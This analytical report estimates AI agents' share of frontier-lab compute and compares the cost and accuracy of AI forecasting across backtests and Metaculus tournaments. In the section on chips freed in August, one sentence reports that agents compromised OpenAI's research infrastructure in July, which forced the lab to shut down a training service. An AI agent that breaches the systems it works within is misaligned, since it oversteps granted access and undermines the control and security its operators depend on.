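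Anthropic has reportedly had about 30,000 agents running at once. That count alone is a poor measure of compute because it doesn't show how busy the agents are. If each wrote 70 tokens a second without stopping, their output would cost $2.7 million a day at a list price of $15 per million tokens. If each spent nine tenths of its time waiting for tests to finish, their output would cost a tenth as much. Neither figure includes the tokens the agents read, which can easily cost more than the tokens they write.

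OpenAI's October figures allow a rough estimate of inference's share of research spending. At least a tenth of the researchers used $23,000 a day or more, and another 40% used at least $2,400, so the average was at least $3,260 a day per researcher. If the research organisation has 1,000 members, a number chosen only for illustration, their agents used at least $3.3 million a day at list prices. Half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 is $68 million a day, so the agents would account for at least about 5% of research compute. If OpenAI's prices exceed its costs by as much as Anthropic's appear to, the share at cost could be less than 1%.

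The true average could be much higher, because a few very heavy users would raise it without changing the median or the 90th percentile. Three more monthly doublings would also multiply either share by eight. But in autumn 2026 the agents' thinking and coding probably still used a small part of OpenAI's research compute. This fits the 100-fold rise OpenAI had reported by July in the share going to internal coding inference, because a share must start at 1% or less to rise 100-fold.

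The researchers seem to value this inference far above its share of the compute. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The survey covered 101 people, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The answers are hypothetical, and they concern losing all the agents. A team willing to give up 30% of its compute to avoid that might still have little use for a few more agents.

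### Little planning, and faster growth in research than in law

The kind of work the agents do matters for analysis because choosing a research direction is a strategic decision. OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort the tokens its agents wrote. The scheme divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category at the start of the year. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of the output.

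A small share of output tokens doesn't necessarily mean a small share of compute, because a count of output tokens leaves out reading. A good one-page plan may rest on a thousand pages of reading. Researchers might also plan with a chatbot, but this could add little to planning's share of output tokens, because OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, produced 99.8% of its staff's weekly output tokens.

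For now, AI's weaker judgement seems to limit its use for planning more than a shortage of chips does, at least among people with generous access to compute. Someone who uses $600 of inference a day can easily afford to ask for a few forecasts. OpenAI's researchers told the company that people are still better at choosing which ideas deserve attention, and that humans came up with most of the main ideas behind its newest models. One specialist in pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training) was not at all sure that people would keep this advantage.

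Differences between departments give another hint. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the output tokens of the median active user at OpenAI rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. Law is the closest of these to policy analysis. The ratio of the median researcher's use to the median lawyer's more than quadrupled, whatever the starting levels were.

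Research use kept rising quickly over the summer. The Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* that the typical research employee's output in August was 124 times its December level.

OpenAI published growth rates for the departments but not the number of tokens or dollars per person. If lawyers began with very light use, they may still use little compute after a 13-fold rise. By June, the average engineer produced 99% of their output tokens with Codex, and the average lawyer or recruiter more than 85%, but these shares show which tool people use, not how much compute they use. Even exact totals for the legal department wouldn't show how much analysis it did, because more than a quarter of what business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding.

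The lawyers' slower growth could mean that their work needs less inference, that they trust the agents less, or that they have fewer tasks a machine can check. Agents can use many tokens on checkable tasks such as coding because they can keep trying until the tests pass. The figures don't show whether OpenAI refused its lawyers compute.

### What happened to the chips freed in August

An interruption at OpenAI in August 2026 is a rare example of how quickly a company finds other uses for its chips. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking. OpenAI therefore required staff to run Astra only in research environments with higher security, which many projects couldn't use immediately. Over the next week, the number of GPUs allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other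 models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

Suppose Astra-class work had 100 GPUs before the restriction. It lost 59, and the other models gained about 50. If those 50 were a 17.2% increase, the other models started with about 290. Astra-class work therefore had about a quarter of the total before the restriction, and the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's staff also described finding other uses for compute that they could no longer use as before under the new rules.

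This suggests that chips at a frontier company rarely stay free for long. A policy team can't count on finding spare chips, even in a week when new rules take about 15% of the GPUs off their usual work. But the evidence covers only one week and only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning. Allocation also doesn't prove use, since a team can leave its GPUs idle. Nor does the quick reallocation show how valuable the new work was. Researchers who couldn't use Astra may have run experiments that they would otherwise have skipped.

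A few weeks earlier, on 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that provided isolated workspaces for training, then restored it with strict limits. Reinforcement-learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI doesn't say whether the chips went to other kinds of training or to customers, or whether some stood idle. Other research could fill the gap in August because the service was running again, whereas the July shutdown affected all the models at once.

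A company could prepare for such a moment by keeping a list of analyses to run whenever research has to stop. Inference for forecasts may not need the same training service, and the chips would briefly have few other valuable uses. OpenAI argues that debates about the pace of AI should consider how best to use compute that falls under new controls.

### The compute outside frontier companies

Analysts can work outside these companies, where most of the world's AI chips probably are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

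Epoch converts chips of different power into equivalent numbers of H100s. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. In September 2026, Epoch published new estimates for the five developers, and the middle values add up to 6.1 million. That is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so the developers' share is likely, but not certain, to be less than half.

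The other chips are also in use, running recommendation systems for social media, models for biology and images, and the services of smaller AI companies. An outside analyst has to outbid those users. By May 2026, when Epoch published its estimate, the rental price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. But an outside team doesn't need many chips. Renting 1,000 H100s would take about 0.01% of the roughly ten million outside the five developers.

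The pool of chips an analyst draws on depends on the model. Someone who uses Claude through Anthropic's API draws on Anthropic's own supply, competing with its other customers and indirectly with its researchers. Cloud companies also run some OpenAI and Anthropic models on chips that the developers don't control, which might add about a quarter to each developer's total. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on suitable rented chips. But Epoch found in October 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by six to seven months on hacking tasks, and the gap in forecasting or policy work may differ.

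The pools of compute are also starting to merge. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than the world total. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. More analysts would then depend on what those two companies choose to sell.

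Epoch estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Outside analysts benefit from this growth even if the frontier companies keep every chip they have, provided that chip rental prices don't rise as fast.

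## Controlled experiments on the cost and accuracy of AI forecasts

Researchers can measure how much a forecast improves with more compute by giving a model the same questions with different budgets and scoring the answers. Company records show roughly how much compute AI companies use, but not how much it improves forecasts. The experiments usually ask about past events, as FutureSearch does in its past-casting, which works only if the model can't look up what happened.

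### Keeping the answers out

A model may have learned the answer in training. Researchers therefore choose events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, although developers' stated cutoffs are only approximate. The model may also find the answer by searching. Search engines can filter results by date, but a page can keep an old date after someone updates the text. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent forecasting an Olympic ski race as if the date were 30 January 2026. Its search engine returned a page dated 9 January that named the medallists, although the race took place in February.

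They switched to a closed archive of 7.36 million news articles, where agents can read only articles published by the simulated date. They also blocked the agents' access to the rest of the internet, because the agents can run commands on a computer. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar archive of 18.8 million articles. A fixed archive makes an experiment repeatable, but it leaves out social media, official statistics and many other sources that a forecaster in real use could read.

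*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) lets its forecaster search the live web, with four safeguards against leaks of later information. The search engine filters by date, and a cheap model then reads each result and discards any that seem to reveal later events. Data tools return figures only up to the forecast date, and the software blocks pages that might show how the question resolved. A different model later checked 2,272 search results from half of the test and judged 341 of them to be leaks. The cheap model had caught 320 of these, but it had also discarded 577 harmless results. The 21 leaks it missed made up 1.5% of the results that reached the forecaster and affected 14 of the 76 questions for which it had searched the web.

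Even a low leakage rate can distort a study of compute, because an agent with a larger compute budget usually reads more. If each result had an independent 1.4% chance of being a leak, an agent that read 20 results would see at least one leak about 25% of the time, and an agent that read 100 would see one about 76% of the time. Extra compute could then seem to improve forecasts when it only gave the agent more chances to find a leaked answer.

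*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this distortion could be. Four models answered the same 300 questions without search, with search limited only by date, and with date-limited search results that a filter model had also screened for later information. GLM-5, for example, scored 45 without search, 56 with the filter and 72 with the date limit alone. Removing the filter raised the four models' scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test.

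Leaks account for only part of those 13 to 16 points. The filter's instructions were to drop anything about a later date, including announced schedules and speculation, and it kept only about two fifths of the results. A real forecaster could read such schedules and speculation, so the filtered test probably understates what the same compute would achieve in practice. The filter did remove most leaks. In a sample of 10,000 results that passed it, a checking model found 137 leaks, and people confirmed all of them.

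Filtering search results also takes compute, which the reported cost of a forecast can leave out. Ma and colleagues allow the forecasting model six steps and four searches of five results each, so the filter model may have to judge up to 20 results per forecast. Their cost figures cover only the forecasting model. This filtering is needed only in tests, because a live forecaster doesn't have to screen for leaks. But Murphy's agent also uses a cheap model to summarise what it finds, and a live forecaster would need those summaries too. Ten searches with ten results each require 100 of them.

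### What a researched forecast costs

Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 events from Polymarket, a prediction market. They replayed each event at several dates, 797 in all, and ran each model four times per date. In the first setting, the model answered from what it already knew. In the second, it could search an archive, read articles and run code. In the third, it also kept a notebook that it carried from one date to the next.

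Most of the questions have more than two possible answers, so the Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all answers and runs from 0 to 2. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771 on average. The market's prices, which the agents never saw, score 0.498. The table shows the estimated cost per forecast and the Brier score for the five models with comparable prices.

| Model | No research | Research | Research and notebook |
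|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.18, 0.650 | $4.45, 0.554 | $3.38, 0.546 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.25, 0.698 | $5.85, 0.564 | $3.90, 0.571 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.20, 0.708 | $4.49, 0.586 | $3.52, 0.583 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.25, 0.725 | $2.74, 0.589 | $2.02, 0.605 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.28, 0.762 | $2.91, 0.603 | $2.66, 0.598 |

Research made a forecast 10 to 25 times as expensive and closed roughly 60% of the gap between the model and the market, a large improvement for a few dollars. But the amount of research explains little of the difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol made 137 research calls per forecast, while Opus 4.8 made 23 and scored only slightly worse. Across the 12 models, the number of searches was only weakly correlated with how much a model's forecasts improved over the course of an event (a rank correlation of 0.31). The amount of new evidence a model recorded in its notebook was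 more strongly correlated with improvement (0.74), though 12 models are too few to establish this firmly.

The notebook cut the cost of forecasts by 8% to 33%, with a median of 24%, but had no clear effect on accuracy. The Brier score improved for six of the 12 models and worsened for the other six. GPT-5.5's forecasts cost a third less, and the change in its score was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have become more accurate, but mainly because it gave fewer unusable answers. On questions where it gave usable answers both with and without the notebook, its scores were almost identical.

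The savings come after the first forecast, when the agent can build on its earlier research. If GPT-5.5's first forecast for each event cost the full $5.85, its later ones averaged about $3.10. Most events in this test had only three forecast dates, so someone who updates a forecast weekly for a year might save more than a third. The agents' forecasts also improved about ten times as much when a lot of new evidence had appeared between dates as when little had. This supports updating a forecast when relevant news arrives rather than on a fixed schedule.

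A notebook can also preserve mistakes. Goel and colleagues gave several agents the poor initial forecasts of a weaker model, Qwen3.6 Plus, and let them update these over three simulated months. None of the agents improved the forecasts enough to match the score for making no forecast, even though GPT-5.5 did much better than that when it started from its own forecasts. It may be worth the extra compute to make a fresh forecast now and then, without access to the old notes.

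More inference may also not make up for missing information. In the test by Ye and colleagues, the market's lead over the average agent more than doubled between the first and last third of an event, from 0.073 to 0.168. Traders may have had information that wasn't in the archive, in which case an agent could reread the same articles many times without catching up.

### The same model at very different prices

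Murphy's agent researched and answered 400 questions five times each for about $250, or 13 cents per run and 63 cents for a forecast that averaged five runs. Without the discount for text that the model had already processed, the total would have been around $1,000. Each run had at most ten steps. The agent saw the market price where one existed, and it beat a simple baseline that used only market prices and historical frequencies. But most of that gain came from questions about data series, such as share prices. On market questions alone, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

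| Study and model | Limit per forecast | Cost per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 120 rounds, 400 tool calls | $5.85 |
| Ye and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 120 rounds, 400 tool calls | $2.91 |
| Ma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 steps, 4 searches | $0.22 |
| Murphy, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 steps | $0.13 |
| Ma and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | 6 steps, 4 searches | $0.002 |

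Opus 4.6 cost about 13 times as much per forecast with the looser limits. The studies used different questions and scores, so the table can't show how the extra spending affected accuracy. But two of the studies tested both Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b, a much cheaper open-weight model, and their results differ on whether the expensive model is worth the cost. Ma and colleagues gave Opus 68.1 points and gpt-oss-120b 66.2, with widely overlapping margins of error. Ye and colleagues found a gap of 0.096 between the two models' Brier scores, about a third of the difference between forecasting even odds on every question and the market.

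The limits could explain this. After filtering, an agent in Ma and colleagues' test may have only about eight search results to read, which leaves a strong model little room to do better research. Agents also had to choose answers without giving probabilities, so better calibration couldn't improve a model's score. In the test with looser limits, gpt-oss-120b gave an unusable answer 19% of the time. A cheap model may be good enough for a quick forecast but a poor choice for a long investigation.

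The design of the agent can matter as much as the price of the model. Murphy had his agent write down a probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions after every step. On a scale where perfect forecasts score 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 70.2 to 73.2. Gemini 3 Flash, which costs a quarter as much per token, rose from 70.3 to 72.3. GPT-5.4 didn't benefit.

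These notes could also remove much of the rereading. In a smaller test, Murphy deleted everything from the agent's history except the instructions, its latest notes and the newest result. On the 92 questions that both versions completed, the version with the shorter history did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. In the earlier example of a 30-step run, the model processed 2.3 million tokens. If it read only 5,000 new tokens and 1,000 tokens of notes at each step, it would process 180,000.

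### Where longer thinking stops helping

Goel and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether more thinking improves forecasts. Their agents forecast 330 questions at once during a replay of January to March 2026. The agents had to come up with the possible answers themselves, such as the name of Nepal's next prime minister, and could decide each day which forecasts to update. In one run, GPT-5.5 took about 3,700 turns and used 12.4 million tokens, not counting text it reread.

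One experiment tested GPT-5.5 at all five of its reasoning settings, from none to extra high. Accuracy and probability scores improved up to "high" but not beyond it. Without reasoning, the model's probabilities were especially poor, even where its top answer was right. The model also searched much more at "high" than at the lower settings, so the improvement came from some mixture of more reasoning and more searching.

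The plateau appeared in one model on a set of very hard questions. GPT-5.5 was right 25% of the time at its highest setting. When Goel and colleagues compared one run from each of the four best models, all four were wrong on 229 of the 330 questions and right on 33. The models' results differed on only the other 68, so a small benefit from extra thinking could easily go unnoticed.

The same compute also came to only about 38,000 tokens per question over the entire three months. When GPT-5.5 worked on each question separately, one day before it resolved, its accuracy rose to 31%, though its probabilities improved little. It had more information by then, so working on questions separately may not be the only reason for the gain. Information clearly affected accuracy, which was only half as high with a single search per question and fell from 25% to 18% when no new articles arrived during the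 simulation.

Ma and colleagues' results are less consistent. GPT-5.4 scored 6.3 points higher on the high setting, and its cost for 300 questions rose from $22 to $36, but the two versions also differed in how randomly the model chose its words. Turning on reasoning made no measurable difference for Kimi K2.5. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the "low" setting beat the default by 7.1 points but cost $19, compared with $8 for the default. The names of these settings are therefore a poor guide to how much compute a model uses.

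### Many separate runs

Test-time scaling can also mean running the same model several times and combining the answers. For a yes-or-no forecast, the benefit of averaging follows a simple formula:

expected Brier score = B + V/K

K is the number of independent runs, V is the variance between them, and B is the error that would remain however many runs were averaged, including every mistake the runs have in common. Averaging five runs removes 80% of V, while averaging fifty removes 98% but takes ten times as much compute.

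One of Murphy's examples is the question of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Five runs gave an average probability of 57%, and the answer was no. One run found that the site used fixed map images, which somebody would have to edit by hand, and gave 28%. The average has a Brier score of about 0.32, compared with about 0.36 for a typical run and 0.08 for the run that gave 28%, so picking that run would have helped far more than averaging did.

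Runs may vary too little for averaging to help much. On market questions, the standard deviation between Murphy's runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.03 when the agent kept structured notes, which makes V about 0.001 (the true figure is somewhat higher because a few questions have a much larger spread). The agent's Brier score on those questions was about 0.025, so averaging even unlimited runs would improve it only slightly. These runs had all seen the same market price, which made their forecasts more similar. Without the notes, V was about ten times as large, and averaging would have helped more.

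Extra runs help much more if somebody can recognise the best one. The Elo scale, used for chess ratings, can measure the gain. A lead of 400 points on this scale means odds of ten to one. Suppose a perfect judge picks the best of ten independent runs to compete against one more run of the same kind. All eleven runs are equally likely to be the best, so the judge's pick has odds of ten to one, a lead of 400 points. Each further tenfold increase in runs adds another 400 points, so the rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the tokens used. This line is an upper limit for independent runs because real judges make mistakes.

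A buyer can use the same line to choose between one long run and ten short ones. If making a run ten times longer gains more than 400 points, the long run is better, even if a perfect judge picks the best of the short ones. If it gains less, the short runs are better, provided that the judge is good enough. In programming or mathematics, tests or proofs can often serve as the judge, but nobody can reliably pick the best forecast before the event.

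In Ma and colleagues' data, the score from repeated runs depends heavily on how the final answer is chosen. Opus 4.6 scored 68.1 on average over three runs. Using the answer key to pick the best run for each question would raise the score to 79.8, although part of that gain is luck, since three guesses at a yes-or-no question often include the right answer. Majority voting, which needs no answer key, scored 65.6. It did worse than a single run partly because some questions ask for a list of answers, and three partly correct lists may all differ. On 18% of the questions, Opus gave the same wrong answer all three times, so more runs might have repeated it.

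Agents that can see one another's forecasts also lose some of their independence. When Goel and colleagues showed three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 the average of their forecasts, the copies converged, even though the instructions rewarded them for differing from the crowd. Copies that worked alone drifted apart. The two sets of forecasts were about equally good, but a converged group gains less from averaging. The agents in a large population may therefore need to use different sources or methods from one another for the population's size to be useful.

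### Building and training a forecaster

Testing a forecaster can cost much more than using it. In Ye and colleagues' study, each of the five priced models made about 3,200 forecasts in each of the three settings. At the prices in the table, that comes to about $118,000, excluding failed attempts. Murphy could test a new version of his agent for $250. A developer could test hundreds of cheap versions for the price of one thorough comparison between expensive agents, but might not learn which version does best with a large budget.

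Developers can compare two versions of an AI forecaster with fewer questions if they give both the same ones and compare the answers one by one. In Murphy's data, differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variance in scores. A paired comparison removes this variance, so developers could need about 62% fewer questions to detect the same improvement.

Training a specialised model needn't be expensive either. Ye and colleagues had a large open model, Qwen3-235B, research past questions, then trained the much smaller Qwen3-30B to imitate its work on 3,965 forecasts, with three passes through the data. If training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, this used about as much compute as 36,000 forecasts by the small model. The large model uses about seven times as much compute per token, so producing the examples adds the equivalent of about 29,000 more. At an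 assumed five cents per small-model forecast, the total is about $3,250, or the cost of about 550 GPT-5.5 forecasts with research.

The training improved the small model's Brier score from 0.924 to 0.749. This is a big gain, but the new score is only slightly better than the score from giving every answer the same probability. GPT-5.5 scored 0.564 on the same events without special training. A buyer who needs millions of rough forecasts might still prefer the small model, but GPT-5.5 would be the better choice for a hundred good ones.

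Foresight-32B, a specialised forecaster from Lightning Rod Labs, also did not beat a good general model. On the 200 questions that both answered, it scored 5.6 points lower than Murphy's agent and no better than the baseline without a language model. Murphy's agent ran on the general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also had the advantage of averaging several runs.

Reinforcement learning would cost more than imitation because the model has to attempt each question many times. If a developer trains on 10,000 questions, with eight attempts at each and two passes through the set, the model makes 160,000 attempts. These cost $8,000 at five cents each, and learning from them adds another $24,000 by the same rule. A larger model could cost at least ten times as much. Forethought argues that developing such tools might use a lot of compute, and judging by these figures, repeated testing with expensive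 agents could account for much of it.

### Questions that a test can score

All four experiments need questions with clear answers that soon become known. Ye and colleagues required each event to begin and end within the same three months, and Goel and colleagues' questions also resolved within about three months. Ma and colleagues let their agents search for material up to the day before the answer came out, when it may already be easy to infer from the news. For one question, about a race in Monaco, a report of the result had appeared by then.

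Researchers also discard most of the questions they start with. Ye and colleagues began with 13,920 events and kept 230, or fewer than 2%. They removed events with too little trading or coverage in the news archive, and events whose market prices implied a nearly certain outcome. Goel and colleagues began with over 10,000 articles and ended with 330 questions. They dropped questions that models could already answer from old news. They also dropped questions that models got wrong even with full web access after the event, because the recorded answers might be faulty.

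This makes the tests fairer, but it favours questions that a few hours of reading can help with. For a question about the next ten years, there may be no article that comes close to answering it, and an agent might have to build a model of the problem or study many historical cases. GPT-5.5's results plateaued in these experiments, but they don't show whether more compute would help with work like that.

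Policy advice is also harder to score. Goel and colleagues can replay history because their agents' forecasts don't change it, whereas a government that asks for advice wants to know what each of its options would lead to. If it adopts the stricter of two export rules, later events can help to check the forecast for that rule, but there is no outcome against which to score the forecast for the looser one.

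## What forecasting tournaments show about spending and accuracy

In live tournaments, the answers can't leak as they can in tests on past events, because nobody knows them yet. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, cites this as an advantage of its FutureEval tournaments for AI systems. The tournaments also attract people who want to win and mostly pay for their own compute, so their choices give some idea of how much spending on a forecast seems worthwhile.

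### How the tournaments work

In spring 2026, 173 forecasting programs, or bots, competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus opened one question every two hours and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer it. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had chosen for their track records, also answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each one and could discuss it among themselves. Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

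Claims based on past questions have been less reliable. Metaculus describes a system by Phan and colleagues that slightly beat a human crowd on 177 old questions, but only after a statistical adjustment that wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts. The advantage disappeared when another researcher informally tested the system on different questions. Faulty dates on search results may have leaked some of the answers.

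Some bots in live tournaments use human forecasts by looking up similar questions on Metaculus or prediction markets. In spring 2026, these bots tended to score higher, though this could be chance. A forecast that uses little compute may therefore also depend on human work that the compute figure leaves out.

### What bot makers spend

After the autumn 2025 tournament, 39 bot makers, including 29 prize winners, described their methods in Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*. The winners' bots made about 28 requests to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the other bots. Bots usually divided these requests between research, forecasting, criticizing the draft forecast and combining the results.

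The top 15 winning bots spent about $1.40 per question, and the bottom half, which seems to mean the other 14 winners, spent about $0.50. This compares very good bots with fairly good ones. Even $1.40 is less than researched forecasts cost in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Over a season of about 350 questions, the difference is only about $315 per bot.

These figures don't prove that spending more caused the better scores. A maker who can afford more calls may also choose a better model or have more time to work on the bot, and someone whose bot is doing well may decide to spend more on it. Reliability also matters, because prizes depend on the total score over the season. The maker of one leading bot estimated that it lost about 150 points by missing ten questions and another 80 through a single mix-up over units.

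The survey sample is also a problem because winners had to answer to receive their prizes, while the ten non-winners chose to answer and may not be typical. The makers estimated their own costs.

Changing one bot's spending and nothing else would be more informative. Several bot makers said that making fewer forecasts per question to save money had backfired. But few have the means to run a controlled test, so they may have drawn that conclusion from a few unlucky questions.

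Bot makers can cut costs substantially if they accept some loss of accuracy. *Deploying a Forecasting Bot* describes how a superforecaster used cheaper models, fewer tokens and less elaborate reasoning to cut the cost of Metaculus's template bot from $0.109 to $0.004 per question, or from about $55 to $2 for a run of 500 questions. The superforecaster expected the bot to do worse, but wanted to test dozens of designs and then add compute back where it helped. The post gives no scores for the cheaper version.

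The spring 2026 survey, reported in Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, found a much weaker link between spending and accuracy. Across 39 bots, the correlation between cost per question and average score was 0.17. The correlation between the number of model calls and average score was 0.20, and neither was statistically significant. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the cost correlation runs from about −0.15 to 0.46, so the data are consistent with either a fairly strong link or none.

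About 62% of the bot makers in this analysis had won a prize, compared with 28% of all participants, so the analysis left out most of the weaker bots, which can hide a real benefit from spending. Of the 33 features Metaculus tested, using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast had the highest correlation with accuracy, at 0.42, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

### The same bot with more reasoning

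Metaculus also enters its own bots, which come closer to a controlled experiment because they all use the same prompt. A typical bot searches for news once, makes five forecasts and combines them. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and the higher setting scored better in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen about once in 256 tries. The pairs aren't fully independent, though, because they answered the same questions.

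Peer score ranks these bots by how much better each did than the other forecasters on the same questions. GPT-5.1 scored 4.6 at the standard setting and 11.3 at the higher one. On yes-or-no questions, a gain of that size is like giving a probability of 64% instead of 60% to what happened. The gains were smaller for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (from 6.2 to 8.9) and GPT-5.2 (from 6.5 to 8.6).

This fits Goel and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5, and judging by Ma and colleagues' costs, the extra reasoning may add only a few cents per question. The tournament is therefore fairly good evidence that the first increase in reasoning is worth paying for, but it doesn't show how far the gains continue.

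More elaborate bots have also begun to beat Metaculus's simple ones. The best simple bot came first in early 2025, second that spring, 14th in the autumn and 18th in spring 2026. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolding, meaning software that organises the model's searches and reasoning, beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimates that new models add about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding raises scores by as much as around nine months of progress in the models.

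Someone who can wait may therefore get similar accuracy from a simpler bot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasters. But the fall to 18th place probably exaggerates the value of scaffolding, because outside makers could switch to newer models during the spring season while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Nine of the ten best-placed outside makers who answered the survey used GPT-5.4, while the best Metaculus bot used GPT-5.1.

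### Bots against professionals

To compare bots with people, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten top bots into one team forecast and does the same for the professionals. It picks the bots by their scores on the questions that the professionals didn't answer, so that luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

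where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
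| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reports the spring 2026 result. The professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored −0.26 in the summer tournament, which is again too close to call.

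Individual bots were further behind. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four of them did. Combining forecasts may help the bots more than the professionals, who can read one another's forecasts and correct their mistakes before a question closes.

Neither result shows that the teams are equally good. The spring interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points in the score across questions. With that much variation, a tournament would need roughly 2,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of one point. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to dismiss as noise, but we can't attribute it to higher spending per forecast, because the models and the bots' designs also changed.

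If a forecast from each of the ten bots cost $1.40, a team forecast cost $14, far less than a team of human superforecasters would charge.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data. His bot beat those of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, though it is unclear how much of that they spent on their forecasters.

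Luck can easily decide a contest with hundreds of entrants. Liang's bot was also leading an AI-only tournament at the time, so it was probably very good as well as lucky. The Cup rewards forecasters for staying close to the truth as long as possible, which may suit a bot that can update its forecasts at any hour. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results rather than strict tests.

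Liang's budget is good evidence that a small developer can build a competitive forecaster on top of existing models. It is weaker evidence that a larger budget would be wasted, because Cup questions resolve within about four months. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that short-term questions limit what Metaculus's results can show, and says that AI hasn't matched human superforecasters in Good Judgment's own client work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and admits that its sample is small, but its objection to short-term questions doesn't depend on that sample. FutureEval's 90-minute window also rules out investigations that take days, whatever the budget.

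### Why larger teams did worse

In its team-size analysis from spring 2026, Metaculus ranked AI forecasting bots by their scores on questions other than those used to evaluate the teams. It then formed teams from the top of the list, so larger teams included lower-ranked bots. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten scored about −2. A team of four had the best estimated score, although the differences among these small teams could easily be noise. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots.

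The pattern was clearer in summer, when the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Wilson also found that teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten.

But each larger team included bots from further down the ranking. Metaculus uses the median forecast on yes-or-no questions, so weaker bots can determine the team's forecast once they are in the majority. Suppose ten strong bots give 80% to an event that happens. If 40 weaker bots join them and each gives 55%, the team's forecast drops to 55%, and its head-to-head score falls by about 37 points. If the team instead adds 40 more runs of the strong bots, the forecast stays near 80%, though the extra runs may waste money.

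Spending more on a larger group can therefore produce a worse answer. At $1.40 each, all 173 spring bots would cost about $242 per question, compared with $14 for the top ten. Running all 173 on all 297 questions would still cost only about $72,000, the same as running 2,000 GPUs for 18 hours at $2 per GPU-hour. An AI company could easily afford that, so the extra bots' weaker forecasts are a better reason to leave them out than their cost.

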